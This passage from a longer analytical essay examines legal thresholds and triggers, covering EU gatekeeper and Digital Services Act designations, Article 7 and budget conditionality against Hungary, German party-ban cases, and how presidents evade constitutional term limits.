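A company can rebut the presumption, but its arguments must "manifestly call into question" whether it is a gatekeeper. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had European turnover below €7.5 billion and argued that its market value exceeded €75 billion mainly because of its business in China. It also described TikTok as a challenger to Meta and Google, with no entrenched position. The EU's General Court dismissed its case in July 2024. In the court's view, ByteDance's value showed that it had the means to expand in Europe, and TikTok had already grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram there.

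ByteDance's argument had some basis, since the Commission had applied a rule meant to help challengers against one of them. But companies can rebut the presumption. In February 2024, the Commission accepted that Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing search engine were not important gateways, although both had enough users to trigger the presumption.

The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the thresholds, after a market investigation. It did this in April 2024 with the iPad's operating system, which had 11 times the required number of business users but slightly too few end users. The Commission expected the number of end users to grow. This power gives companies less reason to stay just below a threshold.

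The thresholds work less well for cloud computing because they count individual users, while cloud companies mostly sell to organisations. A provider can therefore be essential to much of the economy and still miss them. The Commission began investigating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses in November 2025. In June 2026 it preliminarily found that both should be covered, but the six months to comply start only with a final designation. The investigation was meant to take about a year, which is longer than the 45 days under the presumption but shorter than most monopoly cases.

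### 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act sets a simpler threshold, applying its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. They must assess the risks their service creates for elections, public health and basic rights, reduce those risks, and pay for a yearly independent audit. Platforms publish their user numbers every six months. The threshold moves if the EU's population changes by 5 percent, and a service loses its designation if it stays below the threshold for a year.

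Even a count of users can be disputed. The online fashion shop Zalando had about 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 30 million counted, because the EU's Digital Services Act covers platforms and Zalando sells many of the goods itself. In September 2025, the General Court ruled that all of them counted, because Zalando could not show which visitors had seen only its own goods. Putting the burden of proof on Zalando was sensible, because only Zalando could have collected the missing data.

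ChatGPT shows how quickly an AI service can pass such a threshold. OpenAI reported that its search feature had an average of 11.2 million monthly EU users in the six months to October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, just below the threshold. In the six months to September 2025, the average was 120.4 million, more than two and a half times the threshold.

Designation was not automatic, because the Commission still had to decide whether ChatGPT was a search engine, a platform or neither, and whether a designation would cover only the search feature or the whole chatbot. It was still examining this in early 2026. The Act's categories were written before ChatGPT was released, and the Act set deadlines for counting users but none for deciding what kind of service they were using.

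## Article 7 and budget conditionality in the European Union

When a member state weakens its courts or tilts its elections, the other governments decide whether to act against it, and they need its cooperation on everything else. That puts the state in a better position than a company that the European Commission wants to designate as a gatekeeper, which has no vote on the decision. The EU's two main devices against such a state are Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, which can suspend its voting rights, and a 2020 regulation, which can cut its EU funding. No state has lost its voting rights, but Hungary lost access to €6.3 billion in 2022 and has permanently lost about a third of that.

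### From a clear risk to a suspended vote

Article 7 protects the values listed in Article 2 of the same treaty, which include democracy, the rule of law and human rights. The Council of the EU's *Article 7 procedures* describes the steps:

1. A third of the member states, the European Parliament or the Commission proposes a finding that there is a clear risk of a serious breach. The Council, where the governments' ministers meet, hears the accused state. If Parliament consents, the Council can make the finding by a four-fifths majority and send the state recommendations.
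2. A third of the member states or the Commission proposes a finding that a breach is serious and persistent. Parliament cannot propose this, but it has to consent. The European Council, which consists of the heads of state or government, must then agree unanimously.
3. The Council can suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote, by a qualified majority. The state still has to meet its obligations as a member.

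The accused state does not vote on the first finding (ECNL, 2025) or the second, which leaves 26 of the 27 governments. The first finding needs 21 votes, so any six governments can block it, while the second requires unanimity, so a single government can block it. If each of the 26 independently had a 95 percent chance of voting yes, the chance of getting at least 21 votes would be over 99 percent, but the chance of unanimity would be $0.95^{26}$, or about 26 percent.

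Under Article 7, a state loses its vote only in its own case, so two governments under scrutiny can agree in advance to veto sanctions against each other. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, publicly promised Poland such a veto, and the Polish government promised Hungary the same. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele suggested pursuing both cases together so that neither government could protect the other, but the treaty does not clearly allow this. After Poland's government changed in 2023, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, offered Hungary the same protection.

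### Hearings without a vote

The Commission was slow to use Article 7. In 2014 it created a preliminary dialogue with the state concerned, which the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Upholding the rule of law in the EU* called a timid step in the right direction. The Commission opened this dialogue with Poland in January 2016, in a dispute over the country's constitutional court. In December 2017 it gave up on the dialogue and proposed the first Article 7 finding. The Council began hearings on Poland in 2018 but never voted on the proposal.

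Parliament started Hungary's case in September 2018 with a vote that led to a dispute over abstentions. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and it received 448 in favour and 197 against, with 48 abstentions. Support was 69 percent if abstentions were excluded but 65 percent if they were counted, in which case the proposal would have failed. Hungary challenged the result at the Court of Justice, which ruled in 2021 that an abstention is not a vote cast. By May 2025 the Council had heard Hungary eight times, again without voting.

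Article 7 sets no deadline for a vote, so whichever government chairs the Council can schedule another hearing instead. Governments that favoured a finding also had a reason to hold back, because a failed vote would have looked like an acquittal. The unanimity rule cannot explain the lack of a vote, since the first finding needs only 21 votes and can lead only to recommendations. The American administration also avoided a formal decision on Egypt. It never determined whether a coup had occurred, so it did not have to apply its coup rule.

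Poland's case ended after its voters changed the government in October 2023. The new prime minister, Donald Tusk, presented a plan to restore the independence of the courts. In February 2024 the Commission unblocked up to €137 billion in EU funds, and in May it closed the Article 7 case. Much of the plan still needed laws that a president allied with the old government could veto.

### A trigger tied to the budget

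Regulation 2020/2092, in force since January 2021, lets the Council act without unanimity. The Council can suspend or cut EU payments to a state whose breaches of the rule of law damage the EU budget, or seriously risk damaging it, in a sufficiently direct way. The Commission investigates, hears the government and proposes measures in proportion to the damage. The Council then normally has a month to decide by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Blocking a decision takes at least four states with more than 35 percent of the population. Hungary and Poland together have about a tenth of the population, so they could not protect each other under this regulation.

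The required link to the budget makes the regulation much narrower than Article 7. The regulation covers rigged public contracts, because they waste EU money, and a prosecution service that ignores fraud. Hungary's refusal to renew the licence of the radio station Klubrádió had no such link because it cost no EU money, although the Court of Justice later found that it infringed freedom of expression (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*). A government can therefore seriously harm electoral competition without coming under the regulation.

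Hungary and Poland tried to stop the regulation by holding up the EU's seven-year budget. They gave way in December 2020 in return for a promise that the Commission would not propose measures until the Court of Justice had ruled on whether the regulation was legal. The Court upheld it on February 16, 2022, relying on its narrow scope. It held that the regulation does not bypass Article 7, because it requires a genuine link between the breach and the budget, and so protects the budget rather than punishing breaches as such. The two governments had still delayed the regulation's use by more than a year. The Commission opened the procedure against Hungary on April 27, just over three weeks after Orbán had won another election.

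In September 2022 the Commission proposed suspending 65 percent of the commitments, or about €7.5 billion, in three programmes of cohesion funding, which mainly supports poorer regions. In December the Council settled on 55 percent, or €6.3 billion. As Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026) explains, the Council also restricted funding for Hungary's public interest trusts, which run many of the country's universities. Officially, the Council chose the lower figure because Hungary had already made some reforms. But in the same days Hungary dropped its vetoes on an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and on a minimum tax for large companies, so the €1.2 billion reduction may have been part of a bargain.

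In December 2024 Hungary sent the Commission a new law on the trusts, but the Commission found that the law did not remove the risk of conflicts of interest on their boards. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches* reports that the suspension therefore stayed in place.

### Three separate blocks on Hungary's money

Other rules blocked EU funds for Hungary at the same time. The general rules for cohesion and related funds require a state to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights before it receives payments, and the Commission decides whether it does. The post-pandemic recovery fund had its own conditions. When the Council approved Hungary's plan for that money, it set 27 "super milestones" that Hungary had to meet before any payment (Amnesty International Hungary, 2025).

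| Rules | Who decides | Amount blocked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2020/2092 | Council, on the Commission's proposal | €6.3 billion | About €2.1 billion lapsed, and the Council released €4.2 billion in October 2026 |
| Charter conditions on the courts | Commission | €10.2 billion | The Commission released it in December 2023 |
| Recovery fund milestones | Commission, under a plan the Council approved | About €10 billion | In November 2026 the Commission found all but one condition met |

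A state keeps its rights and its money unless someone acts under Article 7 or the regulation, whereas the Charter conditions and the milestones keep money blocked until someone decides to release it. This makes those conditions easier to apply to a reluctant government, but it lets the official who can release the money bargain with it.

The €2.1 billion lapsed because money suspended under the regulation expires at the end of the second year after the year for which it was planned. According to Particle News' *EU strips Hungary of more than 1 billion in funds*, Hungary lost over €1 billion at the end of 2025 and a similar amount a year earlier, which together account for the difference between €6.3 billion and €4.2 billion. The next instalment would have lapsed at the end of 2026.

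The Commission released the €10.2 billion on December 13, 2023, after Hungary had passed a judicial reform. The next day, EU leaders met to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine, which Orbán had threatened to veto. He left the room and let the others agree. *EU Advocate General* (Freund, 2026) reports a suspicion in the European Parliament that the two decisions were connected. Freund is a Green member of that parliament and a long-standing critic of Orbán, but the dates are undisputed.

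Parliament sued the Commission in March 2024. In February 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the EU, proposed annulling the release. According to the Court's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), the Commission had set detailed conditions in 2022 and then allowed payment before the required reforms had entered into force or were being applied, without explaining why. Ćapeta rejected Parliament's claim that the Commission had misused its powers as insufficiently substantiated. The opinion does not bind the judges. It supports the view that the Commission departed from its own test, but leaves open whether the Commission did so to win Orbán's cooperation.

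The Commission was both monitor and enforcer, and it was also seeking a summit agreement that needed Hungary's consent. A government that runs its tax offices on one company's AI would have a similar conflict if a trigger required it to act against that company.

The reform did have some effect. According to the European Commission (2026), a council of judges was still using the powers it gained in 2023, and in January 2026 it publicly defended judges under undue pressure.

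### After Orbán's defeat

On April 12, 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament. Turnout was 79 percent, the highest since the country became a democracy in 1990. Orbán's governments had written many of their changes into laws that only a two-thirds majority, or 133 members, can alter. With 120 seats, Magyar could have governed but not undone those laws. In July the new majority amended the constitution and reduced the number of laws that require a two-thirds majority. Orbán's arrangements were reversible, but reversing them quickly took an exceptional election result.

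In May, Magyar and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed on terms for releasing €16.4 billion, most of it from the recovery fund. IntelliNews' *Hungary reaches historic political deal with EC on unlocking €16.4bn* (2026) puts this at about 13 percent of Hungary's annual budget. The government says it then amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). The government notified the Commission of its reforms under the regulation on September 9. The Council lifted the measures five weeks later, on October 13, whereas the suspension in 2022 had taken almost eight months from the start of the procedure.

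The recovery money followed in November. Euronews' *EU Commission partially clears Hungary's €10bn recovery fund payment* (2026) reports that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for full payment, and that officials expected a "minimal" penalty for the unmet one.

Some observers thought the EU was moving too fast. Wahl cites a warning in May by Scheppele and the lawyer John Morijn that the Commission had released Poland's money too quickly after the country's 2023 election. They wanted Hungary to be paid only once its new laws were being applied, which is also the standard in Ćapeta's opinion. In July the Commission still found few prosecutions and final judgments in high-level corruption cases. Freund (2026), who visited Budapest with two other members of Parliament in the autumn, reports in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* that the reforms largely met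 the conditions but that their effect in practice was not yet clear.

However, a delay past December would have cost the new government another instalment because of its predecessor's breaches. It would also have weakened the mechanism's promise that a country gets its money back when it reforms.

The Article 7 case against Hungary is still open after ministers discussed it in May and June 2026. The Commission could withdraw its proposal in Poland's case, but Hungary's case began in Parliament. Euronews expected Parliament's final decision in early 2027 (*MEPs on track to end Article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*, 2026). The centre-right EPP Group, to which Tisza belongs, argues in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* (2026) that Hungary no longer breaches the EU's values. The government that the procedure was meant to restrain has left office, and the Council has made no findings.

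### Did the money change the government?

Freezing the funds may have helped to defeat Orbán. Liberties (2026), a civil liberties network, describes the frozen funds as a source of "tangible economic and political leverage". The freeze left the government with less to spend while the economy was weak, and Magyar could promise to obtain money that Orbán could not. In Poland, too, a government lost an election while the EU was withholding large sums.

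But voters had plenty of other reasons to reject Orbán. Prices had risen sharply, public services were poor, and Magyar became famous in early 2024 during a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case. The freeze may even have won Orbán some votes, since he could present it as foreign interference. The European Conservative's *EU Court Says Hungary Funds Were Unlawfully Released in 2023* treated Ćapeta's opinion as political pressure just before the election. It is impossible to tell from two defeats how much the freeze contributed, because there was no comparable election without one.

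The effect on policy is easier to see. Orbán's government passed a judicial reform in 2023, when €10.2 billion depended on it, but later let €2.1 billion lapse rather than reform further. Amnesty International Hungary (2026) found that by January 16, 2026 the government had taken no steps to systematically address the Commission's latest recommendations on judicial independence. One would expect this if independent courts and prosecutors threatened the government's hold on power more than losing the money did.

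Magyar's government changed the law within months, but it had campaigned on fighting corruption and would probably have made many of the same reforms anyway. The money more likely affected their timing and detail. Conditional funding seems to work best on governments that are willing to reform and least well on those that gain most from entrenchment.

### Would a number have done better?

In 2013 the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller proposed a Copenhagen Commission, named after the Copenhagen criteria, the standards of democracy and law that a country must meet to join the EU. Candidates undergo years of scrutiny, but nothing comparable applied to members. Müller wanted independent experts to monitor democracy in every member state and warn when it was in danger. The European Commission would then have to cut funds or impose a fine. In effect, this would have separated monitoring from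 enforcement and removed the governments' vote. The European Parliament took up the idea that year, but the governments never created the body.

Such a monitor would have to be outside the country it judges, since Orbán's government stripped Hungary's fiscal council of its staff soon after the council criticised the budget. It would also have to decide what counts as danger. Müller wanted it to use judgement instead of a checklist, and Scheppele gives a good reason for this. She calls Hungary under Orbán a "Frankenstate", assembled from rules that each exist in some respectable democracy but do harm in combination.

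A score that averages the strength of institutions could understate how much the risk of abuse has grown. Suppose five institutions, such as courts, prosecutors and auditors, each have a 60 percent chance of stopping an abuse, independently of one another. The probability that an abuse gets past all five is $0.4^5$, or about 1 percent. If the government weakens each institution until its chance is 30 percent, the average score falls by half, but the probability that an abuse gets through rises more than sixteenfold, to $0.7^5$, or about 17 percent.

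A numerical threshold would have been harder to evade than Article 7's phrase "clear risk". But the Council already had evidence of Hungary's decline, which democracy indices had recorded for years. A threshold would have helped only if crossing it had obliged someone to act, for example by requiring the Council to vote within 60 days. The governments might have voted no, but they would have had to take a public position while the response was still mild.

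The 2026 election is a reason for caution about drastic responses. An indicator of electoral competition might well have put Hungary below its threshold, yet the government lost by a landslide. The indicator could still have been right, since an opposition with a large enough lead can win an unfair election, and Wahl notes that Hungarian civil society groups documented systemic abuses during the campaign. But if Hungary had lost its EU voting rights because of that score, its government would have had a strong argument that the threshold was too strict.

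A European Parliament resolution proposes changing Article 7 to end the unanimity requirement, set a clear timeframe, and have the Court of Justice judge violations. This would require a treaty change, which every member state would have to approve, including any that expects to be accused.

The Court has meanwhile opened a route that needs neither a new treaty nor a vote by governments. On April 21, 2026, it found for the first time that a state had breached Article 2 itself, in a case the Commission brought over a Hungarian law restricting the portrayal of homosexuality and transgender identities to minors. If a state ignores such a ruling, the Commission can ask the Court to fine it. Only "manifest and particularly serious" breaches count. *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* (2026), from the Swedish research institute SIEPS, praises this high threshold because it protects national sovereignty.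 The procedure is still slow, as the Court ruled almost five years after Hungary's parliament passed the law and nine days after Orbán lost the election.

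## Party bans, unamendable clauses and term limits

The EU acts against a member state only after its government has started weakening courts or elections. Some constitutions allow earlier action from inside the country to stop a party or president who might become impossible to remove. In 1937 Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who had emigrated to the United States, called this *militant democracy*. He argued that fascist parties used democratic freedoms to gain power and then abolished those freedoms, so democracies should restrict such parties while they still could.

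An *eternity clause* is a constitutional provision that no majority may amend, however large. Unlike a party ban, which limits who may compete for power, it limits what the winners can do with power. Many constitutions also limit how long one person may be president, and a few make that limit unamendable. Term limits have the simplest indicator, since anyone can count a president's years in office.

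### Germany's two safeguards

Germany's eternity clause is Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, its 1949 constitution. A two-thirds majority in each chamber of parliament can amend most of the Basic Law, but no amendment may affect the principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into states. In 1933 the Reichstag had used a two-thirds majority to let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that breaches Article 79(3), but *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution* (Landau, Dixon and Roznai, 2019) reports that the court has never done so.

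Article 21(2) allows bans on parties that seek to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", or to endanger the state's existence. As Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) explains, only the Bundestag, the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) or the federal government can apply for a ban, and only the Constitutional Court can impose one. Six of the eight judges on the responsible panel must agree. The court has banned two parties in 75 years, the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

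Once a case reaches the judges, they have little discretion. In its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017), the court held that it must declare a party unconstitutional if the conditions are met, without asking separately whether a ban would be proportionate. But nobody is required to apply for a ban. Politicians who compete with the party for votes decide whether to start a case, and they may fear losing in court or looking as if they want to remove a rival.

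### Too weak to ban

The far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) has faced two ban cases. All three possible applicants brought the first in 2001. Theil (2017) explains in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* that it collapsed in 2003 chiefly because the domestic intelligence service had informants among the party's leaders. The judges could not be sure how much of the evidence came from the party rather than from people working for the state. Before a second attempt, the authorities had to withdraw their informants from the leadership, so the intelligence service lost its best source before anyone could use its findings.

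The Bundesrat applied again in December 2013, and the court ruled in January 2017. It found that the NPD was working systematically to replace the constitutional order with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, and that these aims violated human dignity and democracy. But the judges unanimously refused the ban because they saw no real sign that the party could succeed.

This requirement, called *potentiality*, was new. In 1956 the court had held that it could ban the Communists even if they had no prospect of achieving their aims in the foreseeable future. It now required "specific and weighty indications" that success was at least possible. The court set no vote-share threshold. It looks at a party's membership, money, organisation, election results, allies and public offices, and at whether the party uses violence or creates an atmosphere of fear, even if only in some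 regions.

The NPD did badly on almost all of these. It had won 1.3 percent of the vote in the 2013 national election and held no seats in the national parliament or any state parliament. According to the court's summary, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), the party had fewer than 6,000 members, and other parties refused to work with it. The court accepted that the party's members sometimes frightened people, but said the police and the criminal law should deal with such intimidation.

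The court's view is reasonable because banning a party that has no chance of success restricts political freedom and prevents almost no harm. Even certainty about the party's aims would not justify such a ban. But the potentiality test also means that applicants must wait until a party is dangerous, and by then a ban may be much harder to carry out.

Later in 2017, parliament added a milder response by amending Article 21 so that the court can exclude a party with anti-constitutional aims from state funding, even if the party has no prospect of achieving them. In January 2024 the court excluded the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, for six years. The milder response has a lower threshold than a ban, although the same politicians still have to apply for it.

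### Too strong to ban

The Alternative for Germany (AfD) is the opposite case. It won 20.8 percent of the vote in the national election of February 2025, so few people doubt that it could put its aims into practice, but there is disagreement about what those aims are.

On May 2, 2025, the federal domestic intelligence agency reclassified the AfD from a suspected to a confirmed case of right-wing extremism. The agency argued that the party's prevailing idea of the German people was ethnic and led it to disparage whole groups, particularly migrants and Muslims. The AfD sued three days later. On February 26, 2026, the administrative court in Cologne ordered the agency not to use or publish the classification until the court had ruled on the main case, as it announced in *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026).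 The hearing is due to start on March 10, 2027, according to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Verwaltungsgericht Köln will über AfD-Einstufung verhandeln*. Until the ruling, the federal agency can treat the AfD only as a suspected case.

State agencies make their own assessments. Rundschau Online's *Beschwerde von niedersächsischer AfD gegen Hochstufung erfolglos* reports that in October 2026 an appeal court left in place Lower Saxony's upgraded classification of the AfD's state branch. Neither a federal nor a state classification triggers a ban case. A classification gives the agencies more freedom to watch a party and provides evidence to potential applicants for a ban, but the applicants can ignore it. They can also apply without one, since the Constitutional Court would examine the evidence for itself.

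As of early December 2026, nobody has applied for a ban on the AfD. In an open letter in August, more than 1,000 jurists called for immediate proceedings (n-tv, *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD*, 2026). Defence minister Boris Pistorius and Baden-Württemberg's premier, Cem Özdemir, also want a case but do not expect a ban on the whole party (n-tv, *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren*, 2026). A poll in May found 47 percent of respondents against a ban and 38 percent in favour (cited in Correctiv, *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*). The AfD's leader, Alice Weidel, expects an application in 2027, according to the Stuttgarter Nachrichten.

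A large party's aims are harder to prove. The court can attribute leaders' statements to a party fairly easily, but an ordinary member's statement counts only if it was political and the party approved or tolerated it. A large party has many members who contradict one another, and it can afford lawyers who tell candidates what not to say. Careful wording is not a complete defence, because the court looks for a party's real aims behind its official programme.

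A mistaken ban would also do far more damage, because it would take away the choice of a fifth of voters, many of whom would conclude that the other parties had cheated. But failing to ban a party that really would end free elections also becomes more dangerous as the party grows. These two growing risks may be why sensible people disagree so strongly about the AfD, though hardly anyone minded the NPD's survival.

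Timing is also a problem. The second NPD case took just over three years from application to judgment, and the AfD doubled its share of the national vote, from 10.3 to 20.8 percent, in less than three and a half. To get a ruling before the party reached a fifth of the vote, an applicant would have had to apply in 2021 or early 2022. But in 2021 the AfD had just lost more than two percentage points, so a case would have looked unnecessary.

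Waiting could eventually weaken the people who are supposed to respond. In Saxony-Anhalt, the AfD is three votes short of a majority in the state parliament, according to *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab* (Kissmann, 2026). The parliament is due to vote on December 8 on making Ulrich Siegmund the AfD's first state premier, according to Deutschlandfunk. An AfD government there would oversee the state agency that monitors the AfD, and would cast 4 of the 69 votes in the Bundesrat. Four votes would be far too few to block an application to ban the party, but each further state the AfD governed would add more.

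### The Honduran clause that removed people from office

Article 239 of Honduras's 1982 constitution came close to being self-executing. It barred anyone who had been president from holding the office again. Anyone who broke this rule, proposed changing it, or supported someone who did either was to lose their public position immediately and stay out of public office for ten years. The article did not say who would decide whether someone had proposed a change. The constitution also made the term limit unamendable, and the penal code made promoting re-election punishable by five to ten years in prison.

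In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras planned a poll on whether that November's election should include a vote on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents said he wanted to stay in power, which he denied. The November election would also choose his successor, so the plan could not have given him a second consecutive term, though a new constitution might have let him return later. Courts ordered him to stop, but he went ahead. On June 28, the day planned for the poll, soldiers seized him and flew him to Costa Rica, and Congress chose its own leader to replace him.

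Defenders of the removal argued that Zelaya had already lost office under Article 239, so no president had been overthrown. But Congress did not cite the article in its decree, and no court had found that he had proposed re-election. Legal advisers to the country's truth commission concluded that both Zelaya's actions and his removal were illegal, although Landau and colleagues point out that some lawyers disagree. The Organization of American States suspended Honduras. Article 239 was meant to take effect without anyone's decision, but it was used after the fact to justify a removal carried out by soldiers.

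The clause failed altogether when a president's allies challenged it in court. In December 2012 Congress, then headed by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Hernández became president in 2014, and a former president and a group of deputies from Hernández's party then asked the chamber to lift the ban on re-election. Read literally, Article 239 required those deputies to lose their seats at once, but they kept them. On April 22, 2015, the judges set aside the term limit and the penalties that protected it. They accepted that these provisions had the same rank as the rest of the constitution, but said they could decline to apply one to keep the constitution coherent. Hernández won a disputed second term in 2017.

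El Salvador followed a similar course. Its constitution barred a president from serving consecutive terms, made the rule on alternation in the presidency unamendable, and took political rights away from anyone who promoted re-election. In May 2021 a legislature controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber. Four months later, their replacements ruled that he could run again if he stepped aside six months before the new term. He won about 85 percent of the vote in 2024. In July 2025 the legislature abolished the limit, lengthened terms from five to six years and brought the next election forward to 2027.

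### How presidents get past term limits

These two cases fit a wider pattern. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, examined 234 presidential terms that were due to expire in 106 countries between 2000 and August 2018. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did. The researchers counted 60 attempts, of which 40 succeeded:

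| Main strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Have courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Postpone the election | 3 | 3 |

Nobody could dispute how long these presidents had served, so they all changed, reinterpreted or got around the term limit rather than simply ignoring the constitution. Even those who controlled most of the state thought legal cover was worth the trouble.

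All 16 attempts to abolish term limits by amendment succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add a single term failed. These success rates partly reflect who chose each strategy, so they don't show that bolder proposals work better. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that only the most powerful presidents try to abolish the limit, while weaker ones ask for one more term.

Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court that stopped a president's attempt to get around term limits. In 2010 it rejected an amendment that would have let the popular president Álvaro Uribe seek a third term, and Uribe accepted the ruling. Niger's Constitutional Court ruled against a referendum to keep President Mamadou Tandja in office in 2009, but he dissolved the court and held the referendum anyway. The army overthrew him the following year. Courts helped presidents in 12 of the 40 successful attempts (30 percent).

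Colombia's constitution had no eternity clause, but its judges reasoned that the power to amend a constitution does not include the power to replace it. Honduras and El Salvador had explicit clauses with severe penalties, and both clauses failed once the judges had changed. Four countries are too few to prove much, but independent judges and a president willing to obey them seem to have mattered more than the wording.

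Popular resistance was much more effective and caused most of the failures. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters burned the parliament building as its members prepared to vote on letting President Blaise Compaoré run again, and he fled the country. An amendment gives opponents a visible target with a date and a vote, much as Weingast's account of public limits would predict, whereas a court ruling can arrive with little warning and leave nothing to vote down. This may help explain why presidents who relied on judges failed only once, because of a regional court outside the country.

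The figures leave out presidents who wanted to stay but judged the attempt too risky. Most presidents who reached their term limit left, and some would probably have stayed without one. Term limits may therefore do more good than the two-in-three success rate for evaders suggests. They seem to hold back presidents of moderate strength and do least against those who already control the courts and parliament.

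### Binding people who never agreed

Term limits and eternity clauses have a drawback even when they work. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) describes term limits as precommitments that restrict a country's ability to keep a popular leader. Salvadorans who voted for Bukele in 2024 could fairly ask why politicians in 1983 should have been able to stop them. Few of these voters had any say in the 1983 constitution, and many were not yet born.

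The best answer is that a majority should not be able to deny the next majority the choice it had itself. A president who wins an honest election, then packs the courts, takes control of the election authority and rewrites the electoral rules, may never have to win another. Excluding one candidate limits voters' choice, but they can still choose that candidate's party and policies. Under this argument, an eternity clause should protect only what later majorities need to change course, such as regular elections and independent courts. It should not fix a tax rate or an official religion, because that would take choices away from later majorities without protecting their ability to make others.

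The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai offers a different justification. In *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (2017), he distinguishes the people's power to make a constitution from the power to amend it, which the people delegate to institutions such as parliament. He argues that a delegate cannot use this power to destroy the constitution that granted it. This answers part of the complaint about consent, because an eternity clause binds parliament but leaves the people free to adopt a new constitution. Under Article 146, the Basic Law itself expires when the German people freely adopt a replacement.

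That freedom is also a loophole, because somebody has to decide when the people have spoken. A president can call an assembly, fill it with supporters and announce a fresh start. All five presidents who relied mainly on a new constitution stayed in office. Roznai observes that reinterpreting a constitution can change more than formally amending it, as happened in Honduras in 2015.

David Landau and Rosalind Dixon call the use of constitutional procedures to weaken democracy "abusive" constitutional change. In *Constraining Constitutional Change* (2015), they include both amendments and new constitutions in this category and warn that such changes are often difficult to reverse. Their later essay *Healing Liberal Democracies* (2022) adds that governments repair a democracy with the same tools that others use to erode it. Hungary's new majority used them for repair in 2026, but an eternity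 clause would have stopped it if Orbán had used one to make his own rules unamendable.

Honduras protected its presidential term limit too strictly. Article 239 of its constitution punished proposals to change the limit, so people could not even argue for a second term, which most democracies allow. The judges who set the article aside owed their jobs to politicians who wanted that result, but their objection to a ban on political debate was reasonable. A clause requiring, say, a referendum and a delay until after the next election would have restrained the president while still letting people argue for a change.

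### Party bans as a weapon

In Thailand, the evidence suggests that the people who banned parties were less committed to democracy than the parties were, contrary to the assumption behind militant democracy. In 2007 a tribunal appointed after a military coup dissolved Thai Rak Thai, which had won 375 of 500 seats in 2005. The Constitutional Court dissolved Thai Rak Thai's successor in 2008 while that party was leading the government. In 2020 the court dissolved Future Forward, then the third-largest party, over a loan from its leader.

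Future Forward's successor, Move Forward, won the most seats in the 2023 election, but senators chosen under the former military government stopped its leader from becoming prime minister. In August 2024 the court dissolved the party and banned its executives from politics for ten years because the party had campaigned to soften the law against insulting the monarchy. The judges treated the campaign as an attempt to overthrow the constitutional order, although the party had proposed to amend an ordinary criminal law through parliament.

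Germany's potentiality test, which depends on whether a party could achieve its aims, would not have protected Move Forward, because the party had millions of voters and a good chance of carrying out its programme. Only a narrow definition of forbidden aims, applied honestly by judges, can protect such a party. Thailand's courts took a broad view of what threatened the constitution, and the military had shaped the institutions that appointed their judges.

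Turkey's record is more ambiguous. Its Constitutional Court dissolved the Islamist Welfare Party in 1998, although the party had come first in the 1995 election with 21 percent and had led a government. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2003, accepting that a state may act before a party has taken power and begun to dismantle democracy. By then, former members of the party, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had founded a new one and won the 2002 election. In 2008, six of the Constitutional Court's eleven judges voted to dissolve the new party, one short of the seven needed. Erdoğan later concentrated power in the presidency. This history can be read as showing either that the judges had been right to worry or that Erdoğan's movement learned from the bans to take over the courts. In either case, the Welfare Party's voters remained after it was dissolved, and Thailand's dissolved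 parties also returned under new names.

Germany's party bans of the 1950s lasted, but both banned parties were small, and the Communists had won only 2.2 percent of the vote in the 1953 election. Party bans therefore seem most likely to last against parties that pose little danger, though there are too few cases in working democracies to be sure.

A trigger meant to protect electoral competition would be harder to abuse if it depended on what a government did in office rather than what a party wanted. The German judgment on the NPD has more than 900 numbered paragraphs, many about the party's intentions, and a less careful court could use the same kind of inquiry against any opponent. A postponed election, a third term or the dismissal of a whole constitutional chamber is a public event with a date. But such events come later than a party's first hostile speech, so the response has to be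 ready before they happen.

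## Who measures: fiscal councils and statistical agencies as models

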